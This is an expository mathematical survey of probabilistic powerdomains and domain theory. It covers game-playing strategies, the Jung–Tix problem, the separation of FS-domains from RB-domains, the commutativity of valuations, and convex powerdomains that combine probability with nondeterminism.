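*Proof.* A directed set in M whose least upper bound is Heads must contain Heads, so Heads approximates itself. Embeddings preserve this property. Indeed, if a directed set in the larger space has a least upper bound at or above e(Heads), then some member y satisfies p(y) ≥ Heads, so y ≥ e(p(y)) ≥ e(Heads). Now take any map r in [ΔM → ΔM] other than the least one. For each n, let rₙ be the map that returns every move with 1 − 1/n times the probability that r gives it. The maps rₙ increase to r, but none of them is at or above r, so r doesn't approximate itself. Hence e(Heads) would have to be the least element, which is already e(⊥). ∎

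A definite move is a finite piece of information, whereas playing it with probability one is a limit of lower probabilities. The remedy is to put the moves into the equation separately, as Appel did:

A ≅ [ΔA → ΔA] ⊕ M.

Starting from a single point, this sequence grows without limit for both V1 and V≤1, because the moves are available from the first stage.

Stiennon was also unsure whether Δ should contain single distributions. When two agents have several consistent pairs of beliefs and nothing selects one, a set of distributions might describe the situation better. Even at order 0, Stiennon would allow non-empty sets of moves so that an agent can express indifference. If there are two moves and smaller sets count as more informative, these sets have the same order as M, but the bottom element means "either move will do" instead of "no answer yet".

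### Finding the fixed point from inside

The procedure for playing two agents requires fixed points c and d, and the least ones often have zero mass. To allow maximal ones, which assign definite probabilities, Stiennon weakened the equations to c ≥ a(d) and d ≥ b(c). In matching pennies, a Scott-continuous best reply returns the zero-mass distribution when the opponent plays a fair coin. Stiennon pictures such an agent as stuck computing its belief to more and more digits, in case it isn't exactly one half, until a tiny error decides its move. The fair coin lies above the zero-mass distribution, so it satisfies the weaker conditions and the equilibrium is allowed again. For two agents that copy each other, however, every shared distribution still qualifies, so a separate rule is needed to choose one.

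Higher-order agents must also find fixed points themselves. To decide which lower-order agent to send into the game, a higher-order agent needs to know how each candidate would fare, and the answer is a fixed point of the game one level down. Stiennon doubted that a continuous agent could compute this fixed point. The operation that takes each map to its least fixed point is continuous, so a continuous agent can use least fixed points, but the difficulty remains if it needs definite probabilities.

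**Claim.** Let s be a Scott-continuous operation that takes each Scott-continuous map on V≤1({Heads, Tails}) to one of its fixed points. Then s takes the identity map to the zero valuation.

*Proof.* For ε between 0 and 1, let g be the map that multiplies both masses by 1 − ε. Adding ε to the mass of Heads gives a grounded copier, whose only fixed point is certain Heads. Adding ε to the mass of Tails instead gives one whose only fixed point is certain Tails. Since g lies below both of these maps, s(g) lies below both certain Heads and certain Tails, and only the zero valuation does. As ε shrinks to 0, the maps g increase to the identity. By continuity, s sends the identity to zero as well. ∎

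A program that copies its opponent is represented by the identity map. So a continuous agent that correctly predicts grounded games has to predict that two copiers playing each other never move. Stiennon suggested that agents might need a reflective oracle for this step, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced to answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. A comment on *Confusions re* raises the possibility of combining Kakutani fixed points, for reasoning that settles on definite probabilities all at once, with Kleene fixed points, for commitments that players refine step by step.

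## Whether random choice and function spaces fit in one class of domains

A program that takes inputs from A, tosses coins and returns outputs in B is an element of [A → V≤1(B)]. If another program takes that program as input, we need a space of functions on [A → V≤1(B)]. To represent uncertainty about which program it will receive, we also need a space of valuations on [A → V≤1(B)]. Modeling programs that pass random programs to each other therefore requires alternating between function spaces and spaces of valuations, to any depth.

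Random choice and function spaces both fit in the class of dcpos, but much of the theory of valuations depends on the domains being continuous. This includes approximation by simple valuations and the proof that two independent draws may occur in either order. V≤1(D) is continuous whenever D is, but the space of functions between continuous domains need not be. For example, let D consist of ⊥, two incomparable elements a and b above it, and the negative integers in their usual order, all above both a and b. Every directed subset of D has a greatest element, so every element approximates itself and D is continuous.

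**Claim.** The function space [D → D] is not continuous.

*Proof.* If it were, the identity map would be the directed limit of maps that approximate it, and one of them, g, would leave both a and b unchanged. Then g sends each integer x to an integer no greater than x. For each n, let fₙ send every integer x below −n to g(x) − 1 and leave everything else unchanged. The maps fₙ increase to the identity, but none of them lies above g. So g doesn't approximate the identity, which is a contradiction. ∎

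The *Jung–Tix problem* is to find a Cartesian closed class of continuous domains that also contains the probabilistic powerdomains of its members. A Cartesian closed class contains the products and function spaces of its members. In 1998 Jung and Tix called it "annoying and almost embarrassing" that nobody knew whether such a class existed. Mathematicians found one in 2026.

### The candidate classes

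Achim Jung's 1990 classification narrowed the search by showing that continuous domains with a least element have two maximal Cartesian closed classes, the L-domains and the FS-domains.

An *L-domain* is a continuous domain in which the elements below any given element form a complete lattice. The probabilistic powerdomain can fail to preserve this property even for very small domains. Consider the *diamond*, which records which of two programs have halted: ⊥ for neither so far, a for the first only, b for the second only, and ⊤ for both. The diamond is a complete lattice. Suppose we know only that each program halts with probability at least 1/2. This doesn't determine how often they halt together. Exactly one of them might always halt, which gives ½δₐ + ½δ_b, or they might always halt together or not at all, which gives ½δ⊥ + ½δ⊤. Any valuation below both of these gives "both halt" probability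 0 and "at least one halts" probability at most 1/2, so the two programs can't each halt with probability 1/2 under it. The valuations ½δ⊥ + ½δₐ and ½δ⊥ + ½δ_b therefore have no least upper bound among the valuations below δ⊤, and V1 of the diamond is not an L-domain. Jung and Tix credit an example of this kind to Jones.

An *RB-domain* is a dcpo D with a directed family of Scott-continuous maps from D to itself whose least upper bound is the identity. Each map rounds the elements of D down to one of finitely many values. The name stands for "retract of a bifinite domain". A space is a *retract* of another if there are Scott-continuous maps from it into the other space and back that compose to the identity on the first space.

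An *FS-domain* satisfies a weaker condition. Each map f in the family may take infinitely many values, but it must be *finitely separated* from the identity, meaning that there is a finite set M such that, for every x, some m in M satisfies f(x) ≤ m ≤ x. On the interval [0, 1], rounding down to a multiple of 1/n meets the RB condition, provided that each positive multiple is sent to the next lower one. The map that subtracts ε and stops at 0 meets only the FS condition, with the multiples of ε as M. Every RB-domain is an FS-domain, because a rounding map's finite set of values can serve as M.

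### Trees and reversed trees

RB-domains looked promising because one only has to show that V≤1(P) is an RB-domain for every finite order P to prove that the class is closed under V≤1. This is enough because every RB-domain is a retract of a bilimit of finite orders, V≤1 is locally continuous, and Jung had proved that bilimits and retracts of RB-domains are RB-domains.

In 1988 S. Graham published a proof that random choice and function spaces fit in one class of domains. The proof rounds down the weight at each point, and Jung and Tix found that this rounding does not preserve order. For example, in the order ⊥ < ⊤, rounding down to multiples of 0.1 turns a valuation with mass 0.12 at ⊥ into one with mass 0.1 there. Moving half of the original mass up to ⊤ gives a larger valuation, but its two weights of 0.06 both round to 0, so the rounded result is smaller than the first.

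For finite trees that grow upwards from a root, they repaired the argument by rounding down the mass of each set ↑x instead of the weight at x. In the example, the mass of ↑⊥ is 0.12 before and after the move, so it rounds to 0.1 in both valuations. The method works because every open set in a tree is a disjoint union of sets ↑x, and rounding two numbers down before adding them never gives more than rounding down their sum. So V≤1 of a finite tree is an RB-domain.

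In a reversed tree, branches meet as they go up, so every element x except the top has exactly one immediate successor x⁺. The weight at x is the mass of ↑x minus the mass of ↑x⁺. Adding mass at the top increases both masses equally, and this must not shrink the difference between their rounded values. The rounding function must therefore be convex, but a Scott-continuous function on [0, 1] with finitely many values is convex only if it is constant. Subtracting ε is convex, however, and Jung and Tix used it to prove that V≤1 of a finite reversed tree is an FS-domain. They suggested that these FS-domains might not be RB-domains.

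They could not extend either result to all finite orders, and they had no way to pass from finite orders to general FS-domains. They did prove that V≤1 preserves a compactness property of continuous domains with a least element, but the domains with that property are not closed under function spaces.

### Disks and the geometry of rounding

For 36 years nobody knew whether FS-domains and RB-domains were the same. *Scott Function Spaces under One-Sided FS Assumptions* (2026) recounts that Jimmie Lawson had suggested a test case, which Jung recorded. It is the domain of closed disks in the plane, ordered by reverse inclusion, with the whole plane as ⊥. A disk gives partial information about the position of a point, and a smaller disk gives more.

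The disks form an FS-domain. Each pair of numbers ε and R gives a map that enlarges by ε the radius of every disk inside the open disk of radius R around the origin, and sends every other disk to the whole plane. A disk whose centre and radius come from a fixed fine grid fits between each disk and its enlargement, and finitely many such grid disks are enough. As ε shrinks and R grows, the maps increase to the identity.

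On 1 July 2026, Chen, Kou and Lyu (2026), in *FS-domains are not always RB-domains*, proved that the disks do not form an RB-domain. Goubault-Larrecq (2026), in *FS≠RB*, gives a simplified version of the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Represent a disk with centre (y, z) and radius r by the point (−r, y, z) in three-dimensional space. One disk contains another exactly when the vector from its point to the other's lies in the cone C of vectors (t, y, z) with t ≥ √(y² + z²).
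2. If the disks formed an RB-domain, order-preserving maps with finitely many values would approximate the identity as closely as we like on a small box of disks.
3. Such a map is constant except for jumps across surfaces. Because it preserves order, we can group the jumps so that each changes the value by a vector v in C across a surface that faces in a direction w in C. The map's average rate of change over the box is therefore a sum of matrices vwᵀ, in which the entry in row i and column j is vᵢwⱼ.
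4. As the maps approach the identity, these averages approach the identity matrix. The set of all such sums is closed, so the identity matrix must itself be one.
5. For any matrix A, let Λ(A) = A₁₁ − A₂₂ − A₃₃. If v and w are in C, then Λ(vwᵀ) = v₁w₁ − v₂w₂ − v₃w₃, which is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. But Λ of the identity matrix is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a contradiction.

The same calculation for intervals on a line gives 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no contradiction. Intervals do form an RB-domain, since we can round their two endpoints outwards separately. Disks in the plane have no coordinates that we can round independently in this way. Squares with sides parallel to the axes and centres in the unit square do not form an RB-domain either, as Abbadini proved in August 2026 in *Formal squares over the unit square separate FS-domains from RB-domains*.

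A day after the paper on disks, *Characterizing finite posets whose probabilistic powerdomain are RB-domains* (Chen, Kou and Lyu, 2026) settled the question that Graham had tried to answer. For a finite order P, V1(P) is an RB-domain exactly when P has a least element and its *Hasse graph*, which joins each element to its immediate successors, contains no cycle. Such an order is a tree whose root is the least element. Apart from the treatment of missing mass, this is the case that Jung and Tix had proved, and it is the only finite case in which the result holds.

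If P has no least element, every map of the kind that RB-domains require must fix the infinitely many distributions on the minimal elements, so it can't have finitely many values. The reason for excluding cycles is geometric. Small increases in a distribution move mass along the edges of the Hasse graph. A tree with k elements has k − 1 edges, which matches the dimension of its space of distributions, so we can round the mass that has crossed each edge separately. The diamond has four edges, but its space of distributions has only three dimensions. Moving mass from ⊥ to ⊤ through a has the same effect as moving it through b, so rounding the edges separately no longer makes sense. The proof also rules out every other finite-valued approximation.

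The class of RB-domains is therefore not closed under V1. It isn't closed under V≤1 either, since V1 of the diamond is the same space as V≤1 of the reversed tree {a, b, ⊤}. This space is also an FS-domain by Jung and Tix's theorem, so their suggestion about reversed trees was right.

### Approximating through valuations on finite orders

In August, Chen and colleagues solved the Jung–Tix problem with a class they call ωFVA, for "finite-valuation approximable". The ω indicates that domains in the class have countable bases.

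They began by proving that V≤1(P) is an FS-domain for every finite order P. Their approximating maps erode a valuation from the top. At each moment, the *frontier* consists of the maximal points that still have mass, and all of these lose mass at the same rate. If P has n elements and d of them lie at or below the frontier, the rate is (n + 1)ⁿ⁻ᵈ. For {a, b, ⊤}, the rate is 1 while ⊤ has mass, then 4 while both a and b do, and 16 when only one of them is left:

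| Time | Mass at a | Mass at b | Mass at ⊤ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The increasing rates ensure that erosion preserves order. Suppose μ ≤ ν and both erode. The order could fail only after some open set U has equal mass under both. At that moment the frontier of μ lies at or below that of ν. If the frontiers are the same, U loses mass equally fast under both. If the frontier of μ is lower, each of its points loses mass more than n times as fast as each point on the frontier of ν. Since ν has at most n frontier points in U, the mass of U falls faster under μ, and the order holds.

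By time t, every open set has lost at least t of its mass, or all of it if it had less than t. If we round each of the original valuation's weights down to a multiple of a sufficiently small fraction, every open set loses less than t, so the rounded valuation lies between the eroded valuation and the original, as the FS condition requires. This is Graham's rounding again, and it works here because the rule for choosing an element of M doesn't have to preserve order.

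The second step uses these spaces as building blocks. A dcpo D belongs to ωFVA if there are finite orders Pₙ and Scott-continuous maps

D → V≤1(Pₙ) → D

whose composites increase to the identity on D. With Pₙ in place of V≤1(Pₙ), the definition would give the RB-domains with countable bases. The intermediate spaces in ωFVA are usually infinite, but finitely many numbers describe each of their points.

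To show that [V≤1(Q) → V≤1(P)] belongs to the class when P and Q are finite, we have to recover a function f approximately from finitely many of its values. Chen and colleagues record f on a grid of inputs and round each input down to a random grid point, because with deterministic rounding a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. In one dimension, they subtract a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and then round down, so 3.7 becomes 3 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. These probabilities vary continuously with the input. On V≤1(Q), additional random shifts along the edges of the Hasse graph make the rounding respect the order. The reconstructed function returns the average of f over the random grid point. We can take this average because the values of f are valuations.

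The same method works for valuations on V≤1(Q), since we can send the mass at each point to random nearby grid points. Both results then extend from the building blocks to all of ωFVA, which is closed under products, function spaces, V≤1 and V1.

The class contains every *bounded-complete* domain with a countable basis. A domain is bounded-complete if it has a least element and every subset with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The three-point order of moves and the bit strings are examples. But the class leaves out some small orders. Consider the five-element order with ⊥ at the bottom, two incomparable elements a and b above it, and two incomparable elements c and d above both a and b. If this order were in ωFVA, it would be a retract of some V≤1(P). The valuations above the images of both a and b form a convex set, so a continuous path inside that set would join the image of c to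 the image of d. The retraction would map this path to a continuous path from c to d through elements above both a and b. This is impossible, because c and d are the only such elements and they are incomparable.

### All FS-domains with a least element

The results of August left open whether V≤1 preserves FS-domains in general. Xi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains*, then proved that V≤1(D) and V1(D) are FS-domains if D is an FS-domain with a least element. Jung had already proved that the FS-domains with a least element form a Cartesian closed class, so this larger class, which includes the five-element order, also solves the problem.

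The proof starts from a map f on D that is finitely separated from the identity by a set M. The *profile* of an element x is the set of all m in M with f(x) ≤ m. A more informative x has fewer such m above f(x), so its profile can only shrink. There are finitely many profiles, and they divide D into finitely many cells. For each profile S, choose an element x_S from its cell and call h_S = f(x_S) the *anchor*. Two inequalities hold:

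- f(f(x)) ≤ h_S for every x in the cell of S;
- h_S ≤ y for every y whose profile is S or a subset of S.

To prove the first, choose m in M with f(x_S) ≤ m ≤ x_S. Then m belongs to S, so f(x) ≤ m, and applying f gives f(f(x)) ≤ f(m) ≤ f(x_S) = h_S. For the second, choose m with f(y) ≤ m ≤ y. Then m belongs to the profile of y and therefore to S, so h_S = f(x_S) ≤ m ≤ y.

To approximate a valuation μ, Xi and colleagues move the mass at each x down to f(f(x)) and shrink it. If r is the mass that μ gives to the cell of x and all cells with smaller profiles, they multiply by

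(1 − n²b) · w(r), where w(r) = max(0, 1 + b log r).

Here n is the number of profiles, log is the natural logarithm and b is a small positive number. The factor w drops to zero when r is very small, because finitely many intermediate valuations can't keep track of arbitrarily small amounts of mass.

The varying factor creates a problem. When mass moves up from one cell to another, r may be smaller in its new cell, so the output could lose mass although the input has become more informative. To prevent this, they place compensating mass at the anchors. The amount at h_S is (1 − n²b) times the sum, over every profile T that is a proper subset of S, of

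∫₀^{r_T} max(0, w(r_S) − w(s)) ds,

where r_S and r_T are the values of r for the two cells.

For example, suppose there are two cells, b = 0.1, the total mass is 0.8 and the upper cell holds 0.3 of it. Moving another 0.1 into the upper cell reduces w for that mass from about 0.978 to 0.908, which lowers the output by about 0.0042. The compensating mass at the lower anchor rises by about 0.0050, which more than offsets this loss.

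Even with the compensating mass included, the total at the anchors is small enough to leave a gap below μ. An intermediate valuation that places a multiple of some fixed fraction 1/N at each anchor fits in this gap. There are only finitely many such valuations, so the approximating map is finitely separated from the identity.

The remaining difficulty is that these maps need not form a directed family. Xi and colleagues solve it by applying each map twice. Their lemma concerns a collection of finitely separated maps on a continuous domain. If, for any finite list of approximation requirements, some map in the collection meets them all, then the squares of the maps are directed and have the identity as their least upper bound.

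### Strategy spaces that are continuous

To solve domain equations inside these classes, we also need them to contain bilimits. ωFVA does, because it has a property that Chen and colleagues call *saturation*. The definition of ωFVA uses the spaces V≤1(Pₙ) as intermediate spaces, and allowing any members of the class in their place adds no new domains. Let X∞ be the bilimit of a sequence X₀, X₁, … in ωFVA. For each n, projecting X∞ to Xₙ and embedding the result back gives a map from X∞ to itself, and these maps increase to the identity. So X∞ satisfies the definition with the Xₙ as intermediate spaces, and by saturation it belongs to ωFVA.

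The argument for FS-domains is similar. Projecting X∞ to Xₙ, applying a finitely separated map there and embedding the result back gives a finitely separated map on X∞. A single map of this kind can meet any finite list of requirements if n is large enough. The lemma on squares then shows that X∞ is an FS-domain.

Appel's equations also use the coalesced sum ⊕. If D and E belong to either class, so does D ⊕ E, because it is a retract of D × E × {⊥, left, right}. The map into the product records which side an element came from, and the map back uses this record to return the right coordinate. Hence every stage in the construction of

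A ≅ [B → V≤1(A)] ⊕ M and B ≅ [A → V≤1(B)] ⊕ M

lies in ωFVA, and so do the solutions. The equation A ≅ [ΔA → ΔA] ⊕ M, which adds moves to Stiennon's agents of infinite order, has a solution in ωFVA when Δ is V≤1 or V1.

These are the same bilimits that the construction gives over all dcpos, so that construction already produces continuous domains with countable bases. Every strategy in these domains is the limit of a sequence of approximations drawn from one countable list. Computing with the strategies also requires a procedure that lists which approximations lie below which others.

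### Earlier ways round the problem

While the Jung–Tix problem was open, some researchers who needed a semantics for random higher-order programs replaced continuous domains with *quasi-continuous* ones. In these, each point is approximated by finite sets of elements rather than by single elements. Goubault-Larrecq found a class of quasi-continuous domains that is closed under the probabilistic powerdomain and bilimits but not under function spaces. Jia, Jung, Kou, Li and Zhao later showed that every Cartesian closed class of quasi-continuous domains, with all Scott-continuous maps between them, contains only continuous domains, so relaxing continuity in this way could not help.

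Other researchers used different kinds of spaces. A *quasi-Borel space* specifies which functions from the real line into it count as random elements, and quasi-Borel predomains add an order with the limits needed to define recursion. These predomains support higher-order functions and continuous distributions such as the normal distribution. Battenfeld, Schröder and Simpson developed *topological domains*, which are suitably complete quotients of spaces with countable bases. Topological domains allow function spaces and a form of probabilistic powerdomain, but they need not be continuous domains.

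One can also keep the domains and change how they represent randomness. Di Gianantonio and Edalat replace valuations with random variables, which are functions from a fixed probability space to outcomes. Goubault-Larrecq separates types of values from types of computations, so that no single class has to be closed under both constructions. Passing from values to computations in that approach also introduces worst-case choice. Inframeasures instead make worst-case expectations the basic object.

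For many purposes, we can work with all dcpos if we restrict the valuations. Jia and colleagues use the smallest sub-dcpo of V≤1(D) that contains the simple valuations, and write it M(D). Here M is a construction, not the order of moves. Its advantage over V≤1 is that the order of independent draws provably doesn't matter. *A Denotational Product Construction for Temporal Verification of Effectful Higher-Order Programs* (2025) includes M among its models of random choice.

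### Can the order of two draws matter?

Suppose a program draws x from a valuation ν on D, independently draws y from a valuation μ on E, and then receives a payoff h(x, y) between 0 and 1. Drawing y before x should make no difference to the expected payoff, so we expect

∫ (∫ h(x, y) dμ(y)) dν(x) = ∫ (∫ h(x, y) dν(x)) dμ(y)

for every Scott-continuous h. Measure theorists know equations of this kind as Fubini's theorem. If the equation always holds for a class of valuations, the corresponding monad is *commutative*, and a compiler may exchange two independent draws without changing the meaning of a program.

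If ν is simple, both sides of the equation are the same finite weighted sum. Since integrals are Scott-continuous in the valuation, the equation also holds when ν is a directed limit of simple valuations, or a limit of such limits. It therefore holds for M on every dcpo and for V≤1 on every continuous domain, and so for strategies drawn from the spaces in ωFVA. *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) proves the corresponding result for valuations without a bound on their total mass.

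For all continuous valuations on all dcpos, the answer has been unknown since Jones and Plotkin's work in 1989, but researchers have narrowed down where a counterexample could be. A valuation ν is *point-continuous* if, whenever ν(U) > r, U contains a finite set of points such that every open set containing them also has mass above r. The valuation of endless fair coin flips is point-continuous because finitely many short strings account for nearly all the mass of any open set. Length on the real line is not, because tiny intervals can cover any finite set of points. However, the real line with its usual topology isn't a dcpo.

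The equation holds if either valuation is point-continuous, so neither valuation in a counterexample can be point-continuous. *Separating minimal valuations, point-continuous valuations and continuous valuations* (2021) gives the first example of a valuation on a dcpo that is not point-continuous. The paper suggests that a counterexample would need further valuations of different types.

A complementary approach is to enlarge the class of valuations for which the equation holds. *The Central Valuations Monad* (2021) collects the valuations that satisfy it when paired with any continuous valuation on any dcpo. They form a commutative monad larger than M. *Continuous R-valuations* (2022) still listed as unresolved whether they include every continuous valuation, and the question appears to remain open.

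## Sets of distributions and their fixed points

A valuation gives the probability of each outcome, but some choices have no probability. Two players who copy each other can both play Heads or both play Tails, and their programs don't make either equilibrium more likely. A specification may also leave a programmer free to implement either of two moves. Computer scientists call such choices *nondeterministic*. A set of valuations can describe a program that makes both random and nondeterministic choices, with one valuation for each way of settling the nondeterministic ones.

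For example, suppose a program tosses a fair coin. On one result it plays Heads, and on the other it makes an undetermined choice between Heads and Tails. The program plays Heads with probability 1 if that choice always comes out as Heads, and with probability 1/2 if it always comes out as Tails. Intermediate frequencies are also possible, so the program corresponds to the line segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) in the triangle V≤1({Heads, Tails}).

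### Three ways to order the sets

To use least fixed points, we need to know when one set of valuations contains more information than another. *Semantic Domains for Combining Probability and Non-Determinism* (Tix, Keimel and Plotkin, 2004) develops three orders on sets of valuations of unlimited total mass. *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism* (Keimel and Plotkin, 2017) does the same for V≤1. Let D be a continuous domain. For a set A of valuations on D, write ↓A for the valuations at or below some member of A, and ↑A for those at or above some member. All the sets below are non-empty and convex.

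- The *lower convex powerdomain* contains the sets that are closed downwards and under directed limits, ordered by inclusion. It records what may happen. Its least element contains only the zero valuation.
- The *upper convex powerdomain* contains the compact sets that are closed upwards, ordered by reverse inclusion. (A set is compact if, whenever a family of open sets covers it, finitely many of them already do.) It records what must happen, and a smaller set guarantees more. Its least element is the whole of V≤1(D).
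- The *two-sided convex powerdomain* contains the non-empty intersections of a set of the first kind with a set of the second. Here A ≤ B means that ↓A ⊆ ↓B and ↑A ⊇ ↑B. It records both what may and what must happen, and its least element again contains only the zero valuation. This version needs a further compactness condition on D, which every finite order satisfies.

The three versions treat non-termination differently. The table compares how they treat a program that always plays a fair coin, a program that never answers, and a program that makes an undetermined choice between these two behaviours. "The square" is the set of pairs (h, t) with both coordinates at most 1/2.

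| Program | Lower | Upper | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a fair coin | The square | Only (1/2, 1/2) | Only (1/2, 1/2) |
| Plays a fair coin or never answers | The square | The whole triangle | The square |
| Never answers | Only (0, 0) | The whole triangle | Only (0, 0) |

The lower version ignores the possibility that a program never answers, so it doesn't distinguish the first two programs. The upper version treats a program that might never answer as guaranteeing nothing, so it doesn't distinguish the last two. Only the two-sided version distinguishes all three.

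Adding an undetermined option to a program never shrinks ↓A or ↑A. The program therefore stays the same or rises in the lower order, because more is possible, and stays the same or falls in the upper order, because less is guaranteed.

### Best cases and worst cases

Each set also has an equivalent description in terms of payoffs. Let f be a Scott-continuous payoff with values from 0 to 1. A set A in the lower powerdomain gives the best-case expectation of f, which is the least upper bound of ∫ f dν over all ν in A. A set in the upper powerdomain gives the worst-case expectation, which is the smallest of those integrals. The two-sided version gives the interval between them, ordered so that [a, b] ≤ [a′, b′] when a ≤ a′ and b ≤ b′. If f is 1 on Heads and 0.4 on Tails, the program in the opening example has a worst case of 0.7 and a best case of 1.

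These expectations determine the set. For the upper powerdomain, a valuation ν belongs to A exactly when every payoff's expected value under ν is at least its lowest expected value over A. The proof shows that if ν lies outside A, some payoff has a strictly lower expected value under ν than under every member of A, much as a plane separates a point from a convex set in ordinary space.

A worst-case expectation, unlike an ordinary one, need not be additive. Suppose a program makes an undetermined choice between always playing Heads and always playing Tails. A bet that pays 1 on Heads has a worst case of 0, and so does a bet that pays 1 on Tails, but the two bets together always pay 1. Inframeasures are a more general notion that starts from worst-case expectations.

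Tix and colleagues show that loops still get their meaning from least fixed points. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and halts on heads. On tails, it chooses nondeterministically between starting again and running forever. In the worst case, it runs forever after the first tails, so it halts with probability 1/2. In the best case, it always starts again, like the earlier coin-tossing loop, and halts with probability 1. The two-sided semantics therefore gives the interval [1/2, 1].

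### Why the sets are convex

If a program may play either of two distributions, all three powerdomains also include every mixture of the two. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, whose work inspired the construction by Tix and colleagues, imagined a demon that settles each undetermined choice by flipping a coin of any bias. The mixtures belong in the set because nothing rules out such a demon. Including them never changes the best or worst expected payoff, because a mixture's expected payoff lies between those of its components.

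There is also an algebraic reason. Write x ⊕ₚ y for a program that runs x with probability p and otherwise runs y, and x ∪ y for an undetermined choice between x and y. Varacca (2003), in *Probability, Nondeterminism and Concurrency*, considers two natural laws:

- x ⊕ₚ x = x, so a coin toss between identical programs makes no difference;
- x ⊕ₚ (y ∪ z) = (x ⊕ₚ y) ∪ (x ⊕ₚ z), so an undetermined choice that arises on one result of a toss could equally well have been settled in advance.

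By the first law, x ∪ y equals (x ∪ y) ⊕ₚ (x ∪ y). Expanding this with the second law gives

x ∪ y = x ∪ y ∪ (x ⊕ₚ y) ∪ (y ⊕ₚ x).

An undetermined choice between two programs therefore already includes every random choice between them.

Requiring sets of distributions to be convex discards some information about games. Suppose two copiers either both play Heads or both play Tails. The convex set of joint distributions that describes them also contains the distribution that gives each of these outcomes probability 1/2, where the players' moves are correlated as if both could see the same coin. An analyst who has only the convex set cannot tell whether the copiers settle on one fixed equilibrium or follow a shared coin.

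The timing of an undetermined choice also matters. Suppose one program tosses a fair coin and another makes an undetermined guess at the result. If the guess comes after the toss, it may depend on the result, so the probability of a correct guess can be anything from 0 to 1. If the guess comes first, that probability is exactly 1/2. Swapping the two steps therefore changes the possible probabilities, whereas two independent random draws from finite distributions can always be swapped. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin is guaranteed an even chance of winning only if the opponent's undetermined choice cannot depend on how the coin lands.

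### Why the two standard monads do not combine

Valuations form a monad, whose operations are producing a value with certainty and sampling a value before continuing. Non-empty finite sets form one too. There, a program continues from every possible value and collects all the results. The usual way to combine two monads is a *distributive law*. In this case, it would be a uniform rule that turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. Among other conditions, the rule must

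- give the same result whether we rename outcomes before or after applying it;
- turn certainty of a set S into the set of point masses δₓ for x in S;
- turn a distribution over one-element sets into the corresponding single distribution.

**Theorem.** No distributive law of this kind exists.

*Proof.* Varacca credits the idea to Plotkin. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the program makes an undetermined choice between outcomes a and b, and if it lands tails, between c and d. Let R be the set of distributions that a distributive law would assign to this program.

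1. Rename c as a, and d as b. The program now chooses between a and b whatever the coin does, so R must become {δₐ, δ_b}. Before the renaming, each member of R must therefore have had all its mass on {a, c} or all its mass on {b, d}.
2. Instead, rename d as a, and c as b. By the same argument, each member of R has all its mass on {a, d} or all its mass on {b, c}.
3. Together, these conditions imply that each member of R has all its mass on a single outcome.
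4. Now rename b as a, and d as c, in the original program. No undetermined choice remains, so R must become the single distribution ½δₐ + ½δ_c. But renaming turns a point mass into another point mass, which is a contradiction. ∎

The obvious candidate for a law is to choose one member of each set and keep the weights. For this program, that gives four distributions, including ½δₐ + ½δ_d. The first renaming turns this into an even mixture of a and b, which violates the second condition.

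The same failure occurs with other pairs of monads. *Don't Try This at Home* (2018) derives it from a general theorem about operations on two inputs, such as a fair coin toss or a union, that give the same result in either order and return x when both inputs are x. The same theorem rules out a law in the opposite direction, from sets of distributions to distributions over sets.

Keimel and Plotkin explain the algebraic problem with that opposite direction, where the program settles its random choices first. The relevant law is x ∪ (y ⊕ₚ z) = (x ∪ y) ⊕ₚ (x ∪ z). Let w be a fair random choice between x and y. An undetermined choice between w and itself should be the same as w. But if we expand w ∪ w with this law, the two copies of w are resolved independently, and the result is x with probability 1/4, y with probability 1/4, and x ∪ y with probability 1/2. This would have to equal w. Keimel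 and Plotkin prove that such equations make the values of the probabilities irrelevant to the theory.

### Two repairs

Varacca's repair keeps the obvious candidate for the law and changes the notion of a distribution. An *indexed valuation* is a finite list of outcomes with weights, in which the same outcome may appear more than once. The order of the list does not matter, and neither do entries with weight zero. However, a list with two entries for a, each of weight 1/2, differs from a list with one entry for a of weight 1. In algebraic terms, Varacca drops the equation

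(p + q)x = px + qx.

This removes the contradiction. After the first renaming in the proof, the program still has two separate branches, each with an undetermined choice between a and b. The obvious law gives three indexed valuations for it: a on both branches, b on both branches, or a on one and b on the other. Applying the law first and renaming afterwards gives the same three.

A theorem from 1957, which Varacca cites, explains the choice of equation. When we extend operations from elements to sets of elements, an equation is guaranteed to still hold only if each variable occurs at most once on each side. In the equation above, x occurs twice on the right, and when x stands for a set, the two occurrences can refer to different members. The remaining equations meet the condition.

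Varacca interprets the entries in the list as computations and the outcomes as what an observer sees. Under this interpretation, a program that tosses a coin and ignores the result differs from one that never tosses it. Two opponents may therefore have different descriptions even if their move probabilities are identical, which is a drawback if only their behaviour matters.

The other repair uses convex sets. It keeps ordinary distributions but drops the condition that certainty of {a, b} becomes {δₐ, δ_b}, so that it instead becomes the set of all mixtures of δₐ and δ_b. A rule that relaxes the definition in this way is called a *weak distributive law*. *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws* (2021) shows how such laws combine the two kinds of choice and lead to convex sets.

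The result is a monad, so programs can still run one after another. *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2020) defines a version in which finitely many distributions generate each convex set. It then adds termination using a *termination monad*, which attaches one extra element to the set of outcomes.

### Narrowing the set of all distributions

Distinct distributions of total mass one are incomparable, but sets of them can be ordered by reverse inclusion. No other point in the triangle lies above a distribution on the edge h + t = 1, so every closed interval on that edge belongs to the upper convex powerdomain. We can write each interval as the range of probabilities it allows for Heads. The least interval is then [0, 1], which contains every distribution on the edge, and the maximal intervals each contain a single distribution.

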